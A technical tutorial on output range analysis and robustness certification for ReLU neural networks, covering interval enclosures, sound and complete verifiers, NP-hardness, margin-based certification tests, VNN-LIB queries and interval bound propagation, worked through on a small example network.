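# Output range analysis for neural networks: bounding the outputs over an input box and certifying local robustness

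## What output range analysis computes

Output range analysis computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's outputs when the input may vary over a whole region. It returns an interval, or some other simple set, that contains every output the network can produce from that region. Running the network on sample inputs, however many, cannot give this guarantee because it leaves the points in between unchecked. Output range analysis belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs rather than only testing for failures. Engineers want such bounds mainly to ensure that a network steering a machine keeps its commands within limits the machine can tolerate, or to prove that no small change to an image can alter the class a network assigns to it.

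### The network and the set of its outputs

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases; the two steps together make an affine map. Between one affine map and the next stands an activation function, which acts on every coordinate separately. The activation that verification research has studied most is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a number z into max(z, 0). With k hidden layers the network computes

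F(x) = W_k σ( … σ(W_1 σ(W_0 x + b_0) + b_1) … ) + b_k, where σ(z) = max(z, 0),

and once training has ended the weights W and biases b are fixed numbers. One coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the value that enters its activation function is its pre-activation. The neuron is active where the pre-activation is positive and inactive where it is negative (at zero the two cases agree).

A classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax preserves their order, so an analysis of the predicted class can use the logits alone.

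A network small enough to work through by hand makes the later definitions concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs:

- h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) and h2 = max(x1 − x2, 0)
- y1 = h1 + 2.5, y2 = 2·h1 + h2, y3 = h2

At the reference input (0, 0), both hidden neurons are 0 and the logits are (2.5, 0, 0), so the network correctly predicts class 1. If each input coordinate can move by at most ε = 1, the input box is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The image of this square is the set of all logit vectors the network produces over it.

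Each of the two neurons switches between active and inactive across a different diagonal of the square. The diagonals divide the square into four triangles, and the network is an affine function on each triangle.

| Active neurons | Corners of the triangle | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | x1 + x2 + 2.5 | 3·x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 |
| h1 only | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 + 2.5 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 | 0 |
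| h2 only | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 2.5 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| neither | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so it is enough to evaluate each row at three points. The exact output ranges at ε = 1 are [2.5, 4.5] for logit y1, [0, 4] for y2 and [0, 2] for y3. Both y1 and y2 reach their maximum at (1, 1), and y3 reaches its maximum at (1, −1).

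These three intervals give less information than the image itself. In three-dimensional logit space, the first row of the table maps its triangle onto a flat triangle with corners (2.5, 0, 0), (4.5, 4, 0) and (2.5, 2, 2), and the other rows map to the edges of that triangle. The image therefore has no volume, while the three intervals span a 2 by 4 by 2 block. The block contains points that no input produces, such as (2.5, 4, 0). If y1 = 2.5, then h1 = 0, so y2 equals h2, which is at most 2.

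The block is an enclosure, a computed set that is certain to contain the image. (Enclosures are also called over-approximations or output reachable set estimations.) If an enclosure does not intersect the set of forbidden outputs, then neither does the image inside it, and the system is safe. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) states this as a lemma for systems controlled by a network. The converse fails because an enclosure may intersect the forbidden set only at points outside the image, such as (2.5, 4, 0), so an intersection does not show whether the system is safe. In the example, the ranges of y1 and y2 overlap, so the ranges alone cannot show that the network predicts class 1 everywhere in the square. Showing that requires bounding the margin, which is the difference between the two logits.

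### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and a property of the outputs, and checks whether the property holds over the region. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible answers: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A counterexample is an input in the region whose output violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or produces a counterexample.

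Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method that computes one enclosure and stops is also sound, but it is incomplete because a loose enclosure leaves true properties unproved. Some definitions of soundness, such as the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), also require every reported counterexample to be genuine. This is usually easier to check, because anyone can run the network on the reported input. Several current tools aim to be both sound and complete. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, claim that its bounds always contain the true outputs and that, given enough time, it reaches a true-or-false answer on ReLU networks. Their claim appears in the report on a yearly contest of such tools, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The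 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### The range estimation problem

An enclosure can be as wide as one likes, so a useful statement of the task also has to limit its width. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the version from which the subject takes its name. The inputs to their range estimation problem are a ReLU network F with a single output, a closed and bounded region P that linear inequalities describe (a box is the simplest case), and a tolerance δ > 0. The answer is an interval [ℓ, u] that meets two conditions:

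- containment: ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every x in P;
- tightness: u ≤ max F + δ and ℓ ≥ min F − δ, with the maximum and minimum taken over P.

The interval thus contains the whole range and overshoots each end by at most δ. For the logit y2 of the example and δ = 0.1, the interval [−0.05, 4.08] is a correct answer. The interval [0, 6] is not, because it overshoots the upper end by more than δ, and neither is [0, 3.9], because it leaves out some values that y2 takes. A network with several outputs needs one such interval for each.

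An interval is of little use unless it meets both conditions. An enormous interval meets the first, and any interval strictly inside the range meets the second. An interval inside the range is more dangerous in practice because it can be mistaken for a valid bound even though it leaves out some possible outputs.

### Why sampling gives only an inner estimate

Evaluating the example network at the centre of the square and at the four points (±0.5, ±0.5) gives y2 values of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the estimated range is [0, 2], half the true range. More samples would help, but the largest sampled value can never exceed the true maximum, because every sample is an output the network produces. Sampling therefore gives an inner estimate, which proves that certain outputs occur but cannot rule out others. In two dimensions a fine grid would be adequate for most purposes, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels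 has 784 coordinates, and its input box has 2^784 corners, too many to evaluate.

Optimisation does not change this. Gradient ascent moves towards larger outputs, but if it starts at (−0.5, 0) in the example, it never moves, because both neurons are inactive there and y2 is flat. On larger networks it also stops at local maxima below the global one. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on local search alone. Their tool, Sherlock, alternates gradient ascent with integer programming, which either finds a higher point or proves that none exists.

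Some tools nonetheless draw conclusions from inner estimates. SobolBox, which was entered in the 2026 verification contest, treats the network as a black box. It spreads sample points evenly over the input region, picks out the areas with the most extreme outputs, and refines them with a global and a local optimiser. A logic solver then checks whether the resulting bounds leave room for a violation. If they do not, SobolBox reports that none exists. The developer's description of the tool in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, calls the bounds under-approximations and such results "high-confidence but unsound". The contest awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) follows a similar plan with a different sampling scheme and returns "holds" whenever its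 estimated extremes exclude a violation, so those results are unsound too.

*A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing to search for the extremes. This is a random search that accepts some worsening steps early on to escape local optima. The paper defines the problem as finding an interval that contains the range, but it sets no tolerance δ and guarantees convergence only in the limit. A run that stops after finitely many steps returns the best value among the points it visited. This inner estimate may be very good, but the method gives no bound on how far it is from the true extreme.

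Samples can give a sound bound if there is a known limit on how much the output varies between them. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) use a limit called maximum sensitivity, which is how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. They compute it by convex optimisation for networks with monotonic activation functions. They then cover the input region with small cells, run the network once in each cell and widen each result by the sensitivity, which gives an enclosure of the outputs. Inner estimates are also useful alongside an enclosure because they limit how loose it can be. If sampling has found an output of 4 and a sound method has proved that no output exceeds 4.1, the bound is within 0.1 of the true maximum.

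### From robot arms to classifiers

Interval arithmetic, which computes with a lower and an upper bound in place of each number, is decades older than neural network verification. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied it to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, S-shaped activation function. A later survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), describes their work as the seminal contribution. Pulina and Tacchella called a network safe if its output stays between two fixed limits for every input in a box. Their program replaces each value with an interval and the S-shaped curve with a staircase of rectangles that covers it. If this coarse version stays within the limits, so does the network. If it does not, the program runs the real network on the input that caused the violation. If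 the real output is within the limits, the program makes the steps finer and tries again.

Their test case shows that such an analysis can find extreme outputs that ordinary validation misses. A network learned to predict one coordinate of an industrial robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the network on an example left out of training, gave a typical error of 0.024 metres and none above 0.123. The program proved in one round that the output stays within ±0.6 metres across the input box, and after 11 rounds of refinement it proved ±0.575. It also found an input in the box for which the output falls outside ±0.55 metres, at least 0.2 metres beyond anything in the training data.

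Research on the subject grew quickly in 2017, when Dutta and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues published the methods above. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system and proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

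Controllers remain one of the two main uses of output range analysis. Dutta and colleagues mention commands that lock a robotic arm or exceed a car's rated throttle. An output range computed at design time can rule out such commands before the system runs. For a controller in a feedback loop, Xiang and Johnson feed the enclosure of its commands into a model of the physical system, compute an enclosure of the states the system can reach next, and use that as the controller's new input region. Because errors from each step carry into the next, tight enclosures are more valuable here than in a single query.

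The other use is to prove a classifier robust. Dutta and colleagues take a region of slightly altered copies of an image, compute the range of every logit over it, and consider the block that these ranges span. They write that a label is possible for some altered image if and only if the block contains a point at which that label's logit is the largest. In general, only the "only if" part is true. The label is impossible when the block contains no such point, but the block may also contain points that the network does not output for any input in the region. In the example, (2.5, 4, 0) is one of these points, and it makes class 2 look possible.

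### Why exact answers are hard

The hand calculation above gave exact ranges because there were only four triangles. In principle, the same method works for any ReLU network. Fixing whether each neuron is active makes the network affine on the corresponding part of the input box. Solving a linear program (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) gives the best value on that part, and the best of these values over all parts is the best value over the box. Neurons whose pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole box have only one possible state. Neurons whose pre-activation can be negative or positive within the box are called unstable. Each one doubles the number of combinations, so n of them allow up to 2^n linear pieces. Each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations do not occur for any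 input in the box, and a small box tends to leave fewer neurons unstable, though not always. In the example, both pre-activations are exactly 0 at the reference input, so both neurons are unstable however small ε is.

Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid the enumeration for all networks. The decision version of the problem, called reachability, is to determine whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others. Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

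The claim is correct, but both halves of the first proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that positive answers are easy to check, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they gave no argument that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Reachability is therefore easy when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also supplies the missing bound on the size of the input and extends the result to every piecewise linear activation function.

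The other half shows that reachability is at least as hard as 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The idea is to let a network input x_i stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and to build the clauses out of ReLUs. The obstacle is that network inputs are real numbers and may take the value 0.3. The original construction included a small subnetwork meant to exclude such values, and it let them through. Sälzer and Lange replace it with one that computes |x_i − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired the flaw differently in a later version of their paper.)

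A variant of the repaired construction needs only one hidden layer and one output, and it is short enough to state in full. For n variables and m clauses, the network computes over the box 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1

y = Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j),

where s_j adds up x_i for every plain variable in clause j and 1 − x_i for every negated one. Two ReLUs make each absolute value and one makes each clause term, 2n + m in all. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty. For "A or not B or C" the quantity s_j is a + (1 − b) + c, which for values of 0 and 1 vanishes only at a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, the one assignment that breaks the clause. Hence the maximum of y equals n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. This is an output range question in its plainest form, with a single output and an input box of radius ½ around the point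 (½, …, ½), and a program that always found the exact upper end of the range would solve 3SAT.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also give evidence that the problem remains hard when the network has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, but takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer.

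So no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks unless every NP problem is easy. Sampling tools are not sound, methods that quickly compute a single enclosure are not complete, and exact methods take far too long on some queries. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so how often exact methods are too slow depends on the networks people actually build. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, many ReLUs never needed a case split, and their program proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Dedicated tools had until then handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

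## Stating the query: the perturbation box and the certification test

A robustness query consists of a network, a region of inputs around a reference input (usually a small box), and the condition that the true class has the highest logit everywhere in the region. The condition can take two forms, and some robust inputs can be certified with only one of them.

### Writing down the box

Let x⁰ be the reference input and ε the perturbation radius. The input box contains every input x with

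x⁰_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x⁰_i + ε for every coordinate i.

This set is the ball of radius ε in the L-infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute coordinate. All coordinates can change at once, independently of one another. An image has one coordinate for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so their boxes have 3,072 dimensions.

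Pixel values have a valid range, usually 0 to 1, and part of the box may lie outside it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore intersect the box with the valid range. The result is a box whose i-th coordinate runs from max(0, x⁰_i − ε) to min(1, x⁰_i + ε). For example, if ε = 8/255 (about 0.031, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale), a pixel with the value 0.01 would range from −0.021 to 0.041, and clipping leaves [0, 0.041]. The reference value is no longer the midpoint of the interval, so a method that uses midpoints and half-widths has to compute both from the clipped ends.

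A certificate still holds if the box was not clipped to the valid pixel range, because a proof for the larger box also covers the clipped one. However, a counterexample from the unclipped box can have negative pixel values, in which case it is not a valid image.

A mistake in scaling is more serious. Many networks take normalised inputs, where each colour channel has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation σ. A radius of ε in pixel units then becomes ε/σ. If σ = 0.25, a radius of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. Someone who uses 8/255 in normalised coordinates analyses a box a quarter of the intended width, and the certificate holds only for a radius of 2/255 in pixel units. One safeguard is to add the normalisation to the front of the network as an affine layer and state the box in pixel units.

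Published radii are also hard to interpret without their scale. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) specify that they measure ε on images scaled from 0 to 1, and use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In their report on the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign benchmark with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255.

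The radius can differ between coordinates, and a coordinate that stays fixed has an interval of zero width. Another benchmark in the contest uses VGGNet-16, a large image classifier, with boxes that allow anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values to change.

Confining the analysis to the box saves a lot of computation. When Tjeng and colleagues instead bounded an MNIST classifier's neurons over the whole valid input range and imposed the box only afterwards, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, excluding the initial hour spent computing the wider bounds.

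### Why a box, and what it leaves out

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives an early argument for the L-infinity norm. Image files often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier therefore should not change its answer when every coordinate changes by less than that.

Such small changes can still add up. For a linear score w·x, the worst perturbation in the box moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by ε·Σ|w_i|. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 9.6, even though no pixel changes by more than eight brightness steps.

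The formula also shows that a linear function is easy to maximize or minimize over a box. The signs of its coefficients determine which corner to use, so no search is needed. Two linear inequalities per coordinate describe the box completely, so it can be written as constraints in a linear or integer program.

The precision argument supports a radius of about 1/255, but many published radii are much larger, such as 0.3 on MNIST, which is more than 76 brightness steps. At such sizes the box can only represent changes that a person would consider unimportant, and it does so crudely. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The norm gives the same size to a change of ε in one corner pixel and a change of ε in every pixel, although the two look quite different. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial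 Examples* (2018) also uses the box, but concedes that such distances do not measure perceptual similarity adequately and that small geometric transformations also fool classifiers.

Most of those transformations lead outside the box. If an image has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by the full range of 1, and a rotation can do the same. Brightening a whole image by 0.1 changes its pixels by more than three times a radius of 8/255. A certificate for the box gives no information about any of these images. If the radius is large, the box may also contain images that a person would read as another digit, and the query then treats a reasonable prediction as a failure.

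Some other changes can still be expressed as boxes. Three benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe do this in different ways:

- MetaRoom concerns tiny camera movements in a room, for example 0.01 millimetres forwards. Its designers take the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement as the ends of that pixel's interval. The box contains every image the camera takes on the way, along with many that no camera position produces, so a certificate is valid but harder to obtain than it need be.
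- A benchmark on distribution shift places a second network in front of the digit classifier. This network shears the image by an amount that depends on a few extra inputs, and the box limits those inputs instead of the pixels.
- safeNLP concerns sentences. Its designers reword a sentence in several ways, convert each version into a vector of 30 numbers and take the smallest box that contains all the vectors.

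### Why testing the corners does not settle the query

No computer could run the network on every corner of a CIFAR-10 box, because the box has 2^3072 corners, or about 6 × 10^924, unless clipping or a fixed coordinate collapses some of them. Linear functions suggest checking the corners, since a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner.

Even a complete check of the corners would prove nothing, because a network can fail in the interior of the box and nowhere else. Consider a classifier with one input x, the box from −1 to 1, and a margin of

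1 − 4·(max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 0.5, 0)).

The margin is 1 at both ends of the box and at the centre, but −1 at x = 0.5. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the same difficulty for models of physical systems. If a model's output can both rise and fall as an input grows, there is generally no formula for its extremes over a box, so they have to be found by numerical optimisation.

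### Two sufficient tests

Let t be the true class. Suppose a sound method has computed numbers ℓ_j and u_j for each class j such that ℓ_j ≤ y_j(x) ≤ u_j for every input x in the box. The first test compares these bounds directly.

Test A: ℓ_t > u_j for every class j other than t.

If the test passes, then for any x in the box and any rival class j, y_t(x) ≥ ℓ_t > u_j ≥ y_j(x), so the true class has the highest logit at x.

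The second test uses the margins m_j(x) = y_t(x) − y_j(x). Suppose a sound method has computed a lower bound L_j for each rival j, so that m_j(x) ≥ L_j for every x in the box.

Test B: L_j > 0 for every class j other than t.

Here y_t(x) − y_j(x) ≥ L_j > 0 for every x in the box, so again the true class has the highest logit. The reference input lies in the box, so both tests cover it. If the network misclassifies that input, it is a counterexample and neither test can succeed.

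Passing Test A is equivalent to ruling out every rival with the block of logit ranges, as Dutta and colleagues do. Ruling out the rival with the highest upper bound requires some class whose lower bound exceeds that upper bound. No rival's lower bound can exceed it, so this class must be the true class. Its lower bound therefore exceeds every rival's upper bound.

Test B can certify everything that Test A can, because ℓ_t − u_j is a valid lower bound on the margin and bounding the margin directly may give a better one. If the margin bounds are exact, Test B also decides the query. The network is continuous and the box includes its boundary, so each margin reaches its minimum at some input. If that minimum is zero or negative, the rival's score at that input equals or exceeds the true class's score. Test A can fail on a robust network even when every output range is exact.

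The example network shows this at ε = 1, where the exact ranges are [2.5, 4.5] for y1, [0, 4] for y2 and [0, 2] for y3.

| Rival | Lowest y1 minus highest rival logit (Test A) | Lowest margin (Test B) |
|---|---|---|
| class 2 | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 0.5 |
| class 3 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Test A fails for class 2 because the minimum of y1 and the maximum of y2 occur at different inputs. The logit y2 equals 4 only at (1, 1), where y1 is 4.5, so Test A rejects the network for a combination, y1 = 2.5 and y2 = 4, that no input produces. This problem does not arise for class 3, since y1 = 2.5 and y3 = 2 both occur at (1, −1).

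For a box of radius ε, the highest value of y2 in this network is 4ε, the lowest value of y1 stays at 2.5, and both margins have a minimum of 2.5 − 2ε. Test A with exact ranges therefore certifies the reference input for every ε below 0.625, while Test B with exact margins certifies it for every ε below 1.25. Test B's limit is the best possible, because at ε = 1.25 the box contains an input at which classes 1 and 2 tie.

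When there is no formula for this limit, we can find it by repeating the query at different radii. A smaller box lies inside a larger one, so a network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller radius. Tjeng and colleagues note that a binary search over ε can therefore find the distance to the nearest counterexample, as long as the solver can decide each query.

### Merging the margins into the last layer

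Test B needs bounds on differences of logits, whereas the network outputs the logits themselves. The remedy is to make the margins the output of the network. Let h be the vector of values in the last hidden layer, so that the logits are y = Wh + b. Let C be a matrix with one row for each rival, which has 1 in the column of the true class, −1 in the column of the rival and 0 elsewhere. The vector of margins is then

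m = Cy = (CW)h + Cb.

Two affine maps in a row make one affine map. Replacing W by CW and b by Cb gives a network that outputs margins in place of logits, and any bounding method can run on it unchanged. In the example network, C has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and the merged layer is

- y1 − y2 = 2.5 − h1 − h2
- y1 − y3 = 2.5 + h1 − h2

Carrying out the multiplication before computing the bounds makes them tighter. Suppose a method knows only that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. Bounding the logits separately gives y1 ≥ 2.5 and y2 ≤ 2·2 + 2 = 6, so the margin over class 2 is at least −3.5. The merged layer gives 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 from the same information. Separate bounds allow h1 to be 0 in the formula for y1 and 2 in the formula for y2. In the merged layer h1 occurs once, with the coefficient 1 − 2 = −1, so it must take a single value. The new bound is still too low to certify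 the input, because it assumes that both neurons can equal 2 at once, which no input achieves.

Gowal and colleagues call this step the elision of the last layer and show that the merged bound is never looser than the separate one. They also list it among the changes that set their training method apart from earlier work with intervals. (They write the difference the other way round, as rival minus true class, and look for an upper bound below zero.)

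Current tools use the same device. Luna, a C++ program for computing bounds, reads a query's output conditions into a specification matrix C and appends it to the network as a final affine layer. The program then bounds Cy instead of y, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Luna works backwards from the output, so it can substitute through the extra layer exactly. If a query has no output condition, Luna uses the identity matrix for C and returns a separate range for each output. Plain output range analysis and certification therefore differ only in the choice of C in such a tool.

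The matrix C has one row fewer than there are classes, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 rows. Test A can eliminate some of these rows. Tjeng and colleagues drop any class whose upper bound does not exceed the largest lower bound, since its logit can never be higher than that of the class with the largest lower bound. In the example, the exact ranges rule out class 3, so only the margin over class 2 still needs to be checked.

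### Three verdicts

Given a robustness query, a verifier certifies the input if every margin has a lower bound above zero. It reports a counterexample if it has found an input in the box that the network assigns to another class. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

A failed test leaves open whether the network is robust on the box. A lower bound of −1.5 means only that the margin never falls below −1.5, so the margin may or may not become negative. In the example, the bound for class 2 is −1.5 even though the network classifies the whole box correctly. Complete verifiers can also leave some inputs undecided when they have a time limit, although Tjeng and colleagues note that a longer limit lets them settle more queries. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, their verifier settled every query, finding a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proving the network robust at all the others.

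A cautious way to report results is to count undecided inputs as failures. Gowal and colleagues run an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, then fall back on a faster, incomplete method. If neither gives an answer, they count the image as attackable, so the error rate they report may be too high.

Most verifiers look for a counterexample before they compute any bounds. They usually search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box, moves in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and returns any coordinate that has left its interval to the nearest endpoint. It repeats this for some number of steps, then restarts from another random point. Each step takes about as much computation as one training step on a single input, far less than a long exact analysis. If the search finds a counterexample, the query is over, and computing bounds first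 would have been wasted effort because no sound method can certify an input that has a counterexample.

On the example network at ε = 1.5, an attack on the margin over class 2 succeeds from most starting points. At (0.5, 0) both neurons are active and the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, so the search increases x1 until it reaches (1.5, 0). The logits there are (4, 4.5, 1.5), and the network predicts class 2. Neither neuron is active in a quarter of the square, and the search cannot move there, so several random restarts help.

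SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 contest, follows this order. According to its developer's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with two methods that compute linear bounds, and answers "unknown" if neither stage succeeds. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, starts with a simpler search. The contest script in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* tries 100 random samples and computes an enclosure only if none is a counterexample.

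An unsuccessful attack does not certify robustness. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts found no counterexample within ε = 0.1 of an MNIST image of an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classifies as a two.

Designers of contest benchmarks choose queries with the limits of both attacks and bounds in mind. For a benchmark of vision transformers at ε = 1/255, they removed the images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts and those that a standard linear-bound method could easily certify, leaving queries that neither method easily decides. Some queries in SoundnessBench contain counterexamples deliberately planted where PGD has difficulty finding them, so a verifier that certifies such a query is provably unsound.

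### Ties

At ε = 1.25, the input (1.25, 0) gives the example network the logits (3.75, 3.75, 1.25), a tie between classes 1 and 2. Published definitions differ on whether a tie violates robustness. Tjeng and colleagues count an input as a counterexample only if a rival's logit is strictly higher than the true class's, so they permit ties. Gowal and colleagues require the rival's logit minus the true class's to be at most zero, which also permits ties.

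Under a definition that permits ties, a network that outputs the same logit for every class at every input would count as robust everywhere, although it distinguishes nothing. The strict inequality in Test B prevents this because a margin of zero never passes. It also makes the certificate independent of how a program breaks ties. Many programs choose the tied class with the lowest number, which would favour class 1 here but would work against a true class later in the list.

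Exact ties are rare in practice, but some margins are so close to zero that rounding in computer arithmetic can change the result of the certification test.

### The query as a search for a counterexample

Verifiers need a common file format so that different tools can answer the same query. The standard one is VNN-LIB, which accompanies a separate file that contains the network. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample instead of the property to prove. It lists conditions on the inputs and outputs, and a solver has to determine whether any input meets all of them. For the example network at ε = 1, the conditions in the notation of version 1.0 are:

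```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

The operator comes before its arguments. Numbering starts at zero, so Y0 is the logit y1. The first two lines define the box. The third line holds when the logit of class 2 or class 3 is at least the logit of class 1.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. If a solver finds the query satisfiable, it returns such an input as the counterexample. If it proves the query unsatisfiable, it has certified the reference input. If it stops without either answer, the verdict is unknown.

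The third line uses "or" because it negates the robustness property. Robustness requires the true class to have a larger logit than every rival, so an input is a counterexample if even one rival's logit reaches that of the true class. With "and", the query would describe only inputs at which every rival does so, and proving that no such input exists would not establish robustness.

A solver can prove the query unsatisfiable by ruling out the alternatives one at a time. It rules out Y0 ≤ Y1 by proving that y1 − y2 is positive throughout the box, and Y0 ≤ Y2 by proving the same for y1 − y3. These are the two conditions of Test B, and their coefficients are the rows of the matrix C.

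A tie counts as a counterexample with "<=" but not with "<", so at ε = 1.25 the query is satisfiable only with "<=". VNN-LIB 2.0 allows both signs, but the developer of Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 contest, reports that it did not support strict inequalities when he submitted it.

The format can also express an output range question. If we replace the third line with the single condition that Y1 is at least 4.1, a proof that the query is unsatisfiable shows that the logit y2 stays below 4.1 throughout the box. Repeating the query with other thresholds tightens this upper bound, and reversing the inequality does the same for the lower bound. One of the contest's benchmarks, TLLVerifyBench, consists of such threshold queries for networks with two inputs and one output.

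Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or exact definition of what a query means, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers came to accept incompatible variants. Version 2.0 adds the grammar and the definition, and requires each query to declare the number type and dimensions of the network's inputs and outputs. A query can now refer to several networks, or to several copies of the same one. Certification at a single reference input needs only one copy, but a second is useful for properties that compare the outputs at two varying inputs, such as monotonicity, which requires that an output never fall when a chosen input rises.

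## A first enclosure: intervals passed through the layers

Both certification tests need sound bounds on the logits or margins, and interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that takes the least computation. IBP starts from the interval of each input coordinate and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer up to the output, using only the intervals from earlier layers.

### A rule for each operation

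Consider an affine layer z = Wx + b whose inputs x_j lie in intervals with centres c_j and radii r_j (a radius is half the width). The term W_ij·x_j has centre W_ij·c_j and radius |W_ij|·r_j. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so all the terms can reach their extremes together and their radii add up. In matrix form,

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute value of each weight. The bias moves the centre and leaves the radius alone.

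We can also write the same rule in terms of endpoints. If W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, the lower endpoints become W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the upper ones W⁺u + W⁻l + b. A negative weight swaps the endpoints, and a program that ignored the swap would compute intervals that miss real outputs. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) both use this endpoint form.

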